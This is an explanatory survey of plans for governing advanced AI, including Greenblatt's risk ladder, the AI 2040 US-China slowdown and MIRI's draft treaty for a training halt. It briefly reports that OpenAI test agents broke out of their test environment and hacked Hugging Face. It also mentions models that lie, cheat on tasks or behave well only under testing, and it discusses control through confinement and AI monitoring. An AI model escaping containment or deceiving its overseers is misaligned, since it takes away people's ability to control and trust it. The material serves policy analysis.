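# Whole-society plans for advanced AI: what they contain and how their parts depend on one another

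## What a whole-society plan for AI is and what it contains

A whole-society plan for artificial intelligence sets out what governments, AI developers, researchers and the public would each do, and in what order, so that very capable AI arrives without a catastrophe. Most such plans concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. They also concern a possible intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Many people who write these plans expect both within years, so a large part of the planning is about how to gain more time and what to do with it.

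Other documents on AI safety have a narrower scope. A company's safety policy covers the tests it will run on its own models and the safeguards it will add if the results are bad. Even an ambitious plan for one company cannot bind anyone else. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers the choices of an imaginary developer called Magma. Under its plan, Magma should at first scale up its models aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. Later, once AI has sped up its software research severalfold, Magma might aim for a long coordinated pause, but it could not make rivals and governments take part. A law binds everyone in a jurisdiction, but it usually covers only one matter, such as who must report an accident, and has little force over developers abroad.

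Unlike a plan, a forecast may describe an outcome its writer dreads. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a forecast called *AI 2027* that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The forecast's successor, the group's *AI 2040* (2026), mainly recommends a slowdown, called Plan A, that the United States and China agree on. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported this as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040. *AI 2040* also predicts what would follow from the deal, and nobody could judge a plan without such predictions. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, lists many rival proposals and says nobody has publicly gamed out any of them in nearly as much depth. He is judging his own team's work, but the remark matters for any comparison because errors are harder to see in a plan that stays abstract.

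A whole-society plan must also address more than one kind of problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, described five in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In rising order of concern, they are misuse of AI by weak actors, the loss of nearly all jobs, a world war set off by one country's sudden lead, the concentration of power in a few companies, and the loss of human control over AI systems. A company can work on misuse and loss of control, but it can do little about war and is poorly suited to limiting its own power.

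### The parts of a plan

Alignment research is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Without it, a slowdown in AI development would only postpone the danger. The methods it produces may require extra money, time or compute, which people in the field call a safety tax. Kokotajlo compares this to the seat belts and airbags that make a car more expensive. If the methods do require more, someone has to make sure that every developer uses them anyway.

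Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. Developers want it because they may not be able to tell from behavior alone whether a model always behaves well or does so only when it detects a test.

Capability testing measures what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous such as breaking into computer networks. Developers and governments can use the results to decide when stricter precautions should begin. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives whoever decides on the next step specific claims to challenge.

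Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Compute tracking means knowing where AI chips are, who holds them and, in stronger forms, what they are running. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, without having to trust it. Its methods include compute tracking and data centre inspections. Both are meant to expose covert projects, which are secret AI programmes that use hidden chips in breach of an agreement.

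The options for slowing AI development are all meant to let slower work, such as research and law-making, catch up, but they differ in how much they stop. Pacing delays the development of AI above a stated capability while other development continues. A halt stops the training of more capable models, but people can keep using existing ones. Under a capability ceiling, the parties agree on a limit to how capable new models can be and raise it as safety evidence allows.

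Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has most of what it takes to run the model. Securing the weights therefore protects a slowdown in AI development as well as a company's property, because a thief isn't bound by any agreement to slow down. If a careful developer has poor security, a careless rival can steal the results of its research.

Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm from AI that is already in use. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, extends the idea to cybersecurity, economic structures, information ecosystems and institutions. It gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models enable innovation and help prevent a concentration of power, but a society needs robust defences before it can withstand their misuse.

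The last component is how income and power are distributed once AI does most of the work. Kokotajlo worries that people who lose their jobs also lose political influence, because governments have less reason to care about citizens whose labour they no longer need. Plans that address this usually combine payments to citizens with a rule on who may control the most capable systems.

### Why most plans start from chips

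Chips are the easiest input to an advanced AI system to count. Researchers can take ideas to another company and anyone can copy code easily, but chips are physical goods with a short supply chain. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating AI through chips: few firms and factories make them, sellers have records of the buyers, and the data centres that house them in bulk are hard to hide. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare. A government that wants to limit training would therefore have a manageable number of places to inspect.

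Limiting compute works only as long as dangerous AI needs a great many chips. When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one reader objected that researchers might discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Counting data centres would then no longer help. Another reader replied that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, though he gave no derivation for the figure. Compute limits seem certain to weaken somewhat in any case, which is a bigger problem for a halt of thirty years than for a delay of ten. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. If that rate held for five years, a training run that fills an enormous data centre today would need about 1/243 as much compute.

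### A plan or a playbook

Some people who take the danger seriously doubt that a plan is the right thing to want. Holden Karnofsky, a long-standing funder of work on AI risk, prefers a playbook, meaning a set of measures that are each worth taking whether or not the others succeed. He thinks people need a plan when doing nothing means near-certain failure and success requires several things that would not happen by default, as in founding a company. He doesn't think AI is like that. He sees a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow, so each further measure would improve odds that are already well above zero.

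His plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. For each, he describes what a little or a lot of success would do. In his standards scenario, a few companies adopt a rough, voluntary and easily gamed standard for dangerous capabilities, and before long companies that hold out look odd. When governments decide to regulate, they hire the people who ran the standard and copy its rules. In the most successful version, the United States then enforces those rules abroad through soft power or threats, with or without a treaty. He expects even imperfect information security to help a lot, since a theft that takes several months may leave enough time to matter. He is least comfortable with the careful company, which he calls the play with the highest downside, and he discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic.

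The opposing case is that separate successes are not enough unless someone makes sure that people adopt them. If a research group found a protocol that keeps even a misaligned superintelligence under control, it would not protect anyone from a developer who declined to use it. If a new training method solved alignment, but only for companies that rebuilt their infrastructure and retrained their models at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, someone would have to make them do it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to develop AI responsibly has the same problem if neither side can enforce it, or if a third country carries on. On this view, adoption is a separate task, and a collection of independent efforts can easily leave no one responsible for it.

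This criticism is only partly fair to Karnofsky. His picture of success has a second phase, which he calls the deployment problem, in which safe methods exist but someone may still deploy a dangerous system. He proposes standards and monitoring to address it. So the disagreement is about whether imitation and public pressure will spread good practice far enough and soon enough.

The record so far favours his critics. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, collects examples of known measures that nobody has made standard. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gives its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA was still not mandatory when the essay appeared, though the American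 government's AI Action Plan had mentioned it. The writer is a professional advocate and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly, but these examples depend little on the writer's judgement.

*Being Against Handoverism*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz from late 2026, argues that most AI companies and their leaders have no better solution than letting AI systems take charge, though they know how unwelcome that would be. Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan." The essay *What's the short timeline plan* calls Karnofsky's list of useful measures and others like it insufficient for the stakes, though it grants that nobody intended them as extensive plans.

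*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, however, counts eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to succeed, even though it rates that plan as the best from a frontier company. If the conditions were independent and each 90% likely, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Real conditions are rarely independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but a whole-society plan makes the problem worse by adding diplomatic conditions to the technical ones. The essay recommends building in alternatives so that a step can succeed in more than one way. For example, the AI that helps with safety research might turn out to be aligned, or its misalignment might be easy to spot. This is much of what Karnofsky wanted from a playbook, but it doesn't address the worry that a field that rallies behind a single plan may neglect an unpromising idea that would have worked.

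### Greenblatt's ladder

Which plans are feasible depends on how much political will there is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five situations by political will. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. He gives each situation a lead time, which is roughly how long developers could spend on safety work before competition forced them to move ahead.

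| Plan | Who is trying | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its lead over rivals on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with a limited share of its compute | Almost none |
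| E | Almost nobody | None |

The work changes with the plan. Ten years would allow heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in capability. With only a few months, the leading company would hurry to hand the work over to AI systems, and Greenblatt expects the handover might be "janky". The team in Plan D tries to get useful safety research out of its models and prepare a plausibly safe handover. In Plan E, hardly anyone is available to do the work, so creating political will comes first. Greenblatt weighed how likely each situation was against how dangerous it was, and concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

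He also estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. According to the same essay, by July 2026 he had raised the Plan A estimate to about 19% and left Plan D unchanged. Moving from D to A would then cut the risk by 58%, rather than the 84% implied by the earlier figures. These are one well-informed person's guesses, and the Plan A estimate nearly tripled within a year, which shows how uncertain they are. The ranking of the plans seems more reliable than the numbers, but it covers only takeover risk. A world with ten years of lead time could still handle war or the concentration of power badly.

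The CeSIA essay objects that the ladder treats political will as fixed, when advocates can change it. Some evidence supports this. By the essay's count, 40 sitting members of the US Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But discussing a danger is a much smaller commitment than voting for a slowdown.

"Plan A" has two meanings. On the 2025 ladder, it stands for any strong international effort with about ten years available. In writing from 2026, it tends to mean one particular proposal for the United States and China, because *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, gives that proposal the name and contrasts it with alternatives called B, C, D and S.

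### What made the question urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Speaking to 80,000 Hours later that month, Kokotajlo treated the break-in as a real case of lost control. He argued that researchers had seen the elements of such an event before, but that this time they occurred together outside the laboratory. The agents were far from superintelligent and people could still stop them, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is also somewhat alarming that OpenAI failed to confine even agents this limited.

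Over the following weeks, developers stopped parts of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards. By then Anthropic's chief executive had called for pacing across the industry. But each company had decided for itself when to stop and what would be safe enough to resume, and no agreement required its rivals to wait.

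## A slowdown agreed by the United States and China that lets development continue

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, recommends a slowdown that would hold rivals to a common limit. The slowdown would delay superintelligence until about 2040 while companies in the United States, China and elsewhere kept building and selling AI. The six authors wrote the plan as a year-by-year story, with supplements that give the reasoning.

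*AI 2040* does not predict that governments will adopt Plan A. Without intervention, AI systems in the story would take over all AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would follow within the year. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, that date comes from Thomas Larsen, who started the project and thought at the time that there was about an even chance of progress that fast. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, and told 80,000 Hours that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

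### Four principles and the problems behind them

The deal rests on four principles, and Kokotajlo considers buying time the most important. Governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions, so AI research would continue at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades instead of accelerating as AI systems took it over. This is the plan's main defence against losing control of AI, because developers would have time to find out whether they can trust one generation of systems before using it to build the next.

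Total research transparency comes next. Companies would publish how they train their most capable models, but keep the weights and customers' use of the models private. Outside researchers could then spot unsafe practices, and a company's leaders would find it much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to them.

Another goal of the plan is for AI to spread widely, so that dozens of companies in many countries have systems of similar quality. Kokotajlo worries about a wide gap between the AI available to a few insiders and the AI available to everyone else. He would rather AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite. If the gap stayed narrow, no chief executive or president would have sole command of the best systems, and other governments would have less reason to risk a war to avoid falling hopelessly behind. He expects slower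 progress and open research to produce most of this spread without much separate effort.

The remaining principle, reversibility, is needed because chips would keep accumulating during the deal, so if it collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. Kokotajlo puts the difference at ten or even a hundred times. The increase in the scenario appears larger. The thresholds that Hamamoto reports for the 2029 chip declarations imply a world stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip), and the figure for 2034 is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. Under the plan, the two sides would therefore destroy the compute built during the deal if it broke down.

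The plan also includes a citizens' dividend, which would replace wages lost when AI takes people's jobs. To counter misuse by terrorists and criminals, it relies on models that refuse dangerous requests and on heavy spending to harden society. Kokotajlo admits that this is perhaps his least satisfying answer.

### From a stopgap deal to superintelligence

In the story's first two years, 2027 and 2028, AI agents do a growing share of office work but still need people to manage them. Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election, and by then the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget.

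In 2029 the president proposes an end to the race and China accepts. Chinese leaders have been worrying about lost jobs, social unrest, rogue AI, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. The initial deal is deliberately crude. All new training stops, while existing models keep running. A total stop on training is easy to check because inspectors need only establish whether anyone is training a model, not how capable it will be. Large chip owners and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and inspectors visit until each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. By the end of the year most other countries have joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

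The deal's date is a weak point. Kokotajlo's median forecast implies at least an even chance that AI systems will already be doing all AI research when the president offers the deal.

In *Introducing Plan A*, training resumes in 2030 under a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Over five years, capability rises to that of the top human experts, a level the leading companies would otherwise have reached in 2030.

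The slowdown would hardly feel slow to people living through it. Kokotajlo reasons that each AI as good as a human expert is in effect an extra worker, and that the number of these workers grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. Once they outnumber people, he argues, the whole economy grows nearly as fast. Hamamoto, who checked the text again in October 2026, gives real growth of about 50% for 2032. In the July interview with 80,000 Hours, the figure was around 85% for 2032 and 2033. In the story, governments find such growth destabilising and use tradable permits for compute and robots to limit it to about one doubling a year.

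The authors say they are uncertain about the exact figures, which come from their own economic model, but the plan's political appeal depends on them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, which reported criticism from people who want AI to advance faster. *Introducing Plan A* argues that a surplus on this scale could satisfy everyone, including those critics. If growth were far lower, the plan might be less disruptive, but it would be harder to win support for it.

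In the plan, AI systems match or surpass the best human experts in every field in 2035, and governments stop allowing more capable ones. Companies can still make more copies of existing systems. The plan is based on the view that people can control AI at this level, even if it isn't fully trustworthy, by confining it to secure data centres and having other AI systems watch it. The pause comes at this point because this approach isn't expected to work on a superintelligence. Vast numbers of expert-level systems then work on alignment, and if they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

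By 2040, in the story, they have succeeded, and governments begin to hand over authority. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself in *Introducing Plan A*, distinguishes two layers of government. AI systems take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders continue to run policy. Before long, people can no longer shut the AI systems down, and a careful move to superintelligence begins. The whole preceding decade is preparation for this handover, which nobody can reverse.

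### National regulators under a common ceiling

Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them, and every member of the Consortium can verify what happens in the other members' data centres. This requires smaller concessions from Washington and Beijing than a shared authority would, since neither has to take orders from a body that the other might come to dominate. It also suits the aim of spreading power, because anyone who captured a single regulator with authority over every frontier project would control all of them.

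Kokotajlo models cooperation between the two governments on the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. American and Soviet officials planned the war together and stayed in constant contact, although their countries had recently been close to enemies and the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project. For the slowdown, he imagines hundreds of officials on each side talking every day. A signed treaty alone would not be enough, because the rules would have to change as the technology did.

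Even with national regulation, the two countries have to raise the ceiling together, so they must agree on when that is safe, and in the story they never seriously deadlock. The role of other countries is even vaguer. Kokotajlo says that every country with a significant AI programme or part of the chip supply chain has to be involved, but concedes that the authors "handwave" over how much power each would end up with. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote, and who follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. That might satisfy a country with no AI industry, but the Netherlands could ask for more, because it is home to the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for frontier chips.

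### The case for a middle speed

One argument against going fast is that testing can miss failures. A model may behave well only while it has to, so developers cannot rely on releasing a system, watching for problems and fixing them. Kokotajlo also expects that developers will have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps with a different design. Each delay may be short, but they add up, and safer methods may take more time as well. He therefore thinks a few extra months would almost certainly be too little.

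He isn't sure that ten years would be enough either, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve the problem in a few years. This is a large part of why Plan A lets development continue. He thinks the world needs AI of roughly human ability to do the safety research, so stopping well short of that level would mean giving up the most useful researchers it could have. Someone who thinks that humans could solve alignment unaided, or that AI at that level would already be too dangerous to use, has much less reason to accept the plan.

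Alexander gives other reasons in *Introducing Plan A* why going too slowly is dangerous, and he thinks the biggest is that the deal would fall apart. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years before a new American president withdrew from it. These cases are good evidence against a plan that needs fifty years, but they give little reassurance about one that needs ten. An agreement made in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach 2040.

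Covert projects also advance over time. The paper assumes that each side cheats as much as it can, and calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

Meanwhile, hardware and algorithms improve for everyone, until a few scattered machines would be enough to cheat on the agreement. Alexander says that modest measures can slow this process, but that stopping it might require authoritarian controls or slowing economic growth in general.

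These pressures reinforce one another. Better algorithms make a hidden stock of chips more useful, and a deal that looks close to collapse gives each side more reason to hide chips. Alexander adds another reason to limit the delay, which the main text omits. AI could help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so people live with those risks for longer if they wait to use it. He thinks this reason allows a delay of decades at most, slightly longer than the other reasons do.

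Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors had modelled the best length for the slowdown, but he could remember only that the result was not far from the round figure of ten years. He would extend the slowdown if alignment research was going badly or society seemed to be in chaos. He might shorten it if alignment looked good and the next administration had already said it would abandon the deal. Governments that expect the agreement to collapse could therefore end the slowdown before they have all the safety evidence they would like. That may be the right choice if the alternative is an open race, but it means the least patient country determines how long the more careful ones can wait.

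A real attempt would also probably gain less time than the story shows. Hamamoto reports estimates by Eli Lifland, a co-author who wrote the supplement comparing plans. If governments try Plan A from early 2029, Lifland's median estimate is about six years between the first AI that automates coding and the first AI capable of taking over the world. In a race, he expects about one year. Plan A would therefore gain about five years, compared with ten in the story.

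### Progress from compute rather than from algorithms

AI systems become more capable when developers use more compute or find better algorithms, meaning better designs and training methods. The Consortium tries to get most of the improvement from compute, because a government can switch off or destroy a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm that has leaked.

Destroying the chips built under a failed deal would not erase what researchers had learned while it held. The race would restart with the old amount of compute but newer methods, and the more those methods had improved, the further the world would be from where it started. Over ten years, the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimated would compound to a factor of almost 60,000. Better algorithms also help a covert project more than bigger data centres do, because cheats can copy a method more easily than they can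 obtain another million chips.

Plan A also calls for companies to publish their research. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication is what has driven AI forward. His main example was the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success. He wanted governments to treat AI research much like nuclear secrets, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing results. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not hold back the two governments. If inspectors from both countries saw a very efficient unpublished algorithm, each government could run it on hidden chips.

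Kokotajlo's answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the plan still depends on governments restraining algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure than the number of chips. Algorithmic progress consists of ideas, so governments can slow it only indirectly, for example by limiting how much compute companies may use for experiments. That would work fairly well only if most algorithmic progress depends on large experiments.

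A commenter on the announcement argued that an algorithmic breakthrough would have a bigger effect under Plan A than in a world that had limited chips and let algorithms improve. By the mid-2030s, the world would have an enormous stock of chips running comparatively inefficient software. If the restraint then failed and someone found a much better algorithm, they could apply it to all that hardware at once.

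An employee of Lightcone, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, proposed just such a world in the same discussion. He had worked on the scenario for months and calls his alternative "Plan A*". Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but not restrict algorithms, expecting the shortage of compute to slow algorithmic progress too. He thinks that in many cases this alone would give the world 15 to 30 more years. There would be less hardware to destroy if the deal collapsed, and the deal would restrict the input that inspectors can see. But the progress that did occur would be the kind that nobody can reverse, and the world would give up most of the growth that is supposed to make a slowdown popular. The choice depends largely on how much a shortage of chips would slow research, which nobody has tested at anything like this scale.

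### The authors' odds

80,000 Hours published its interview with Kokotajlo alongside the authors' estimate of a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A would happen. According to Hamamoto, the comparison supplement gave the range as 3 to 15% by October. Lawfare's introduction to another interview mentions that Kokotajlo had already changed his own estimate. The table gives the October figures. Its letters refer to the scenario's own alternatives, not to the rungs of Greenblatt's ladder. The two middle columns show Lifland's medians if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and the last column shows the range across five of the authors.

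| Plan | What the United States does | No takeover by misaligned AI | Great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
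| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. He estimates a 28% chance that misaligned AI takes over under Plan A. Assuming that a great future requires avoiding this, his estimates also imply a 30% chance that people keep control of AI but the result is still not great. So even though he recommends slowing down, he considers it far from a complete solution.

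Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, where the odds of death are one in six. Greenblatt's latest estimate of the chance of AI takeover under strong international cooperation was about 19%. The three men's estimates range from 15% to 28% even though they all worked on the same scenario. Part of the spread may come from differences in what each was estimating, since Lifland's median covers poor attempts at the plan as well as good ones.

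A plan can be worth promoting even if its odds are low. If advocates shifted ten percentage points of probability from a race to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 4.7 points on Lifland's figures, which is a large gain if the estimates are roughly right. But the same effort might raise the odds of a less ambitious plan by more, if that plan were much easier to bring about. The odds alone can't settle which plan to promote, because they don't measure how much advocacy would change them.

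### What a written scenario can test

The AI Futures Project calls its method scenario scrutiny. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and looks for the places where the story becomes hard to believe or the side effects become ugly. The group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test and that people rarely apply it to their own proposals. It points to similar work by military planners, who game out a war over Taiwan in great detail, and by climate and pandemic agencies.

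Writing a plan out year by year does expose problems. A list of policies might include a slowdown without mentioning the chips that would pile up during it, but anyone who has to state how much compute exists in 2034 is likely to notice them. Similarly, once the authors had estimated how expert-level AI would affect economic growth, they needed to explain how governments would cope with it.

In the shorter stories about the alternative plans, the United States and China fail to reach an agreement because Washington will not let Chinese inspectors check American data centres. In Plan A, the two governments face much the same crisis at the same moment, but the United States lets the inspectors in. One American decision therefore largely explains the difference between the recommended future and the ones the writers fear. This is useful for policymakers to know, but it reflects the writers'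 understanding of China and is not evidence of what China would do.

The method also makes a large assumption. Alexander explains that the United States in the story "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they would benefit. This is reasonable in advice to American policymakers, since it shows them what would follow if they took it. But the case for hurrying depends on the deal being fragile, and a change of American government is one of the most likely causes of its collapse. The story barely tests that danger because it assumes the United States never backs out.

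Each added detail also makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written, so the authors' odds can only apply to something like Plan A. Detail can also make it hard to tell advice from plot. The dates, for example, are not meant as recommendations. Alexander says that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and that if trusted AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time. Kokotajlo says nobody in 2037 should stick to a plan written in 2026.

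War games avoid some of these weaknesses because different people play each government. Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100. In most of them no global shutdown takes place, but the United States and China agree to one fairly often, usually too late, after a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue. These results support the idea that rival governments could agree to something drastic, but they count against the timing in the story, where the governments act a year before it would have been too late.

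Kokotajlo and his co-authors have kept revising the plan since they published it. Within three weeks he had changed his mind about the first step, and told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

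## An international halt to frontier training

Plan A opens with a complete stop to training in 2029 and lifts it the following year. Some people think governments should keep the stop in place for ten years or even several decades.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty and explains the reasoning behind its articles. *AI 2040* calls this approach Plan S. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed another version, which would build the halt into the chips.

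### The case for stopping

MIRI's staff don't think developers are on course to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence. They point out that developers still fail at much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking models into producing blocked content and stopping models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. This evidence from 2025 shows that current training is unreliable, but not how hard alignment will be. Scher and colleagues argue that the case for a halt doesn't depend on being certain of disaster. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high if AI came to outperform people at every task.

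Another argument for a halt is that developers could train a dangerous model without noticing, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Plan A deals with this by raising capability in small steps and testing at each one, which works only if no single step is large enough to make a model dangerous before it can be tested.

It would also be hard to reverse course after a dangerous model had been trained. Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft treaty, estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during normal training. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Inspectors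 would then have to monitor how people used every small group of chips that could run it. It is far easier to stop before such a model exists, but nobody knows when one will be trained.

A halt is also easier to check than a capability ceiling, which is why Plan A begins with a halt. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

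Governments might not need such a blunt rule, however. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, where they could read code, internal messages and records of compute use. They could check whether companies were obeying a rule as specific as a ban on AI systems doing research by themselves. But each government would have to let its main rival see almost everything its leading companies do, which may be harder to accept than a cruder limit.

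### The MIRI draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

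Other countries would gain access to chips and AI services by joining, and could face sanctions if they refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The limits on training are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

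| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft treaty limits training compute to less than companies had already used when MIRI published it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the permitted amount. MIRI's staff chose a low limit because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute. They would rather limit capability directly if anyone could predict it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were over the limit, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall the downloaded copies, so the draft allows existing models to stay in use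 and prevents only large modifications. In practice, AI capability would stay at the level it had reached when the treaty took effect.

To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, though some might have to move small clusters to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic efficiency would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower threshold would catch more cheating, but governments would struggle to find clusters that small.

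Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could cap how many the world makes each year. In the data centres, inspectors might use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check that nobody was training a banned model. If they couldn't be confident of this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

When a country suspects cheating, it can request an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council must approve every request by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

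Penalties escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the offending project. Scher and colleagues want governments to treat the creation of a superintelligence by a country outside the agreement as they would a mass thermonuclear exchange. Barnett says enforcement could mean military force in extreme cases. A halt meant partly to prevent a war over AI would therefore depend on the threat of war, as some efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have.

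Much of today's AI use would stay legal. People could keep using existing chatbots, and companies could develop specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, even above the training limit if the technical body granted an exception. The world would lose the next generation of general-purpose models and any discoveries they might have led to. MIRI's staff accept this loss, as well as the loss of America's lead and harm to industry and financial markets. Someone who thinks that more capable AI would soon cure major diseases will believe the world has much more to lose from a halt of several decades than someone who expects modest improvements.

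### Whether to restrict research

Better algorithms would soon undermine the limits on training. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimated, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 unregistered chips could then train it in a week. Barnett reports estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, and at that rate the same reduction would take less than fourteen months.

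A single discovery can also greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start. If research continued freely, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually home computers. MIRI's staff doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

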